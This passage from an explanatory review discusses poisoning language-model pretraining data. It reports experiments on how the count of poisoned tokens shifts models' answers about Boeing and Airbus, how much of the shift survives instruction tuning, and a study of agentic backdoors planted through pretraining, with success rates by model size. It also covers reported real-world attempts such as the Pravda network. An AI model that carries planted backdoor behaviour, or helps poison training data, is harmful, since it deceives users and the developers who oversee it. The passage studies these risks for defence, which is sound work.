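Before instruction tuning, the number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the shift better than their share of the training data. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points when trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, or 0.01% of its data. The model with 709 million parameters shifted by 11.1 points when trained on about 280,000, or 0.001%. With ten times as many poisoned tokens, and so ten times the share, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

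This complicates the idea that count matters only for triggers. The web contains plenty of clean text about Boeing and Airbus, but perhaps little that compares them in the poison's question-and-answer form. Here too, larger models may simply have learned more from each example.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining differences are small and were measured with only 20 test questions for each of three company pairs, so the exact order of the larger models means little.

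Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend in agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and later training on clean data, the strongest backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts in a 600-million-parameter model and on 92.7% in a 4-billion-parameter model. When they cut the poison for a weaker backdoor to 0.0005%, its success rate in a single run fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, although the remaining 2,500 or so documents were still ten times the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor.

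Whether later training removes pretraining poison therefore seems to depend on the planted behaviour, and possibly on how it was planted. Souly and colleagues had already called the earlier evidence inconclusive, and they didn't test whether their own 250-document backdoors would survive a realistic version of this training.

### Reports from outside the laboratory

It is unclear whether anyone has changed a commercial language model by poisoning its pretraining data. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a protest movement that hopes to make future models less useful by filling the web with misleading or corrupted material. The article gives no example of a model that got worse as a result, and notes that companies filter and review their data before training.

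The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, may be a more organised attempt. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that researchers have described the network as a coordinated effort to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, and that popular chatbots have cited websites associated with it. But many chatbots search the web when they answer, so a citation doesn't show that the network's articles affected their training.

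The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that attacks haven't happened. A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and outside researchers can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data.
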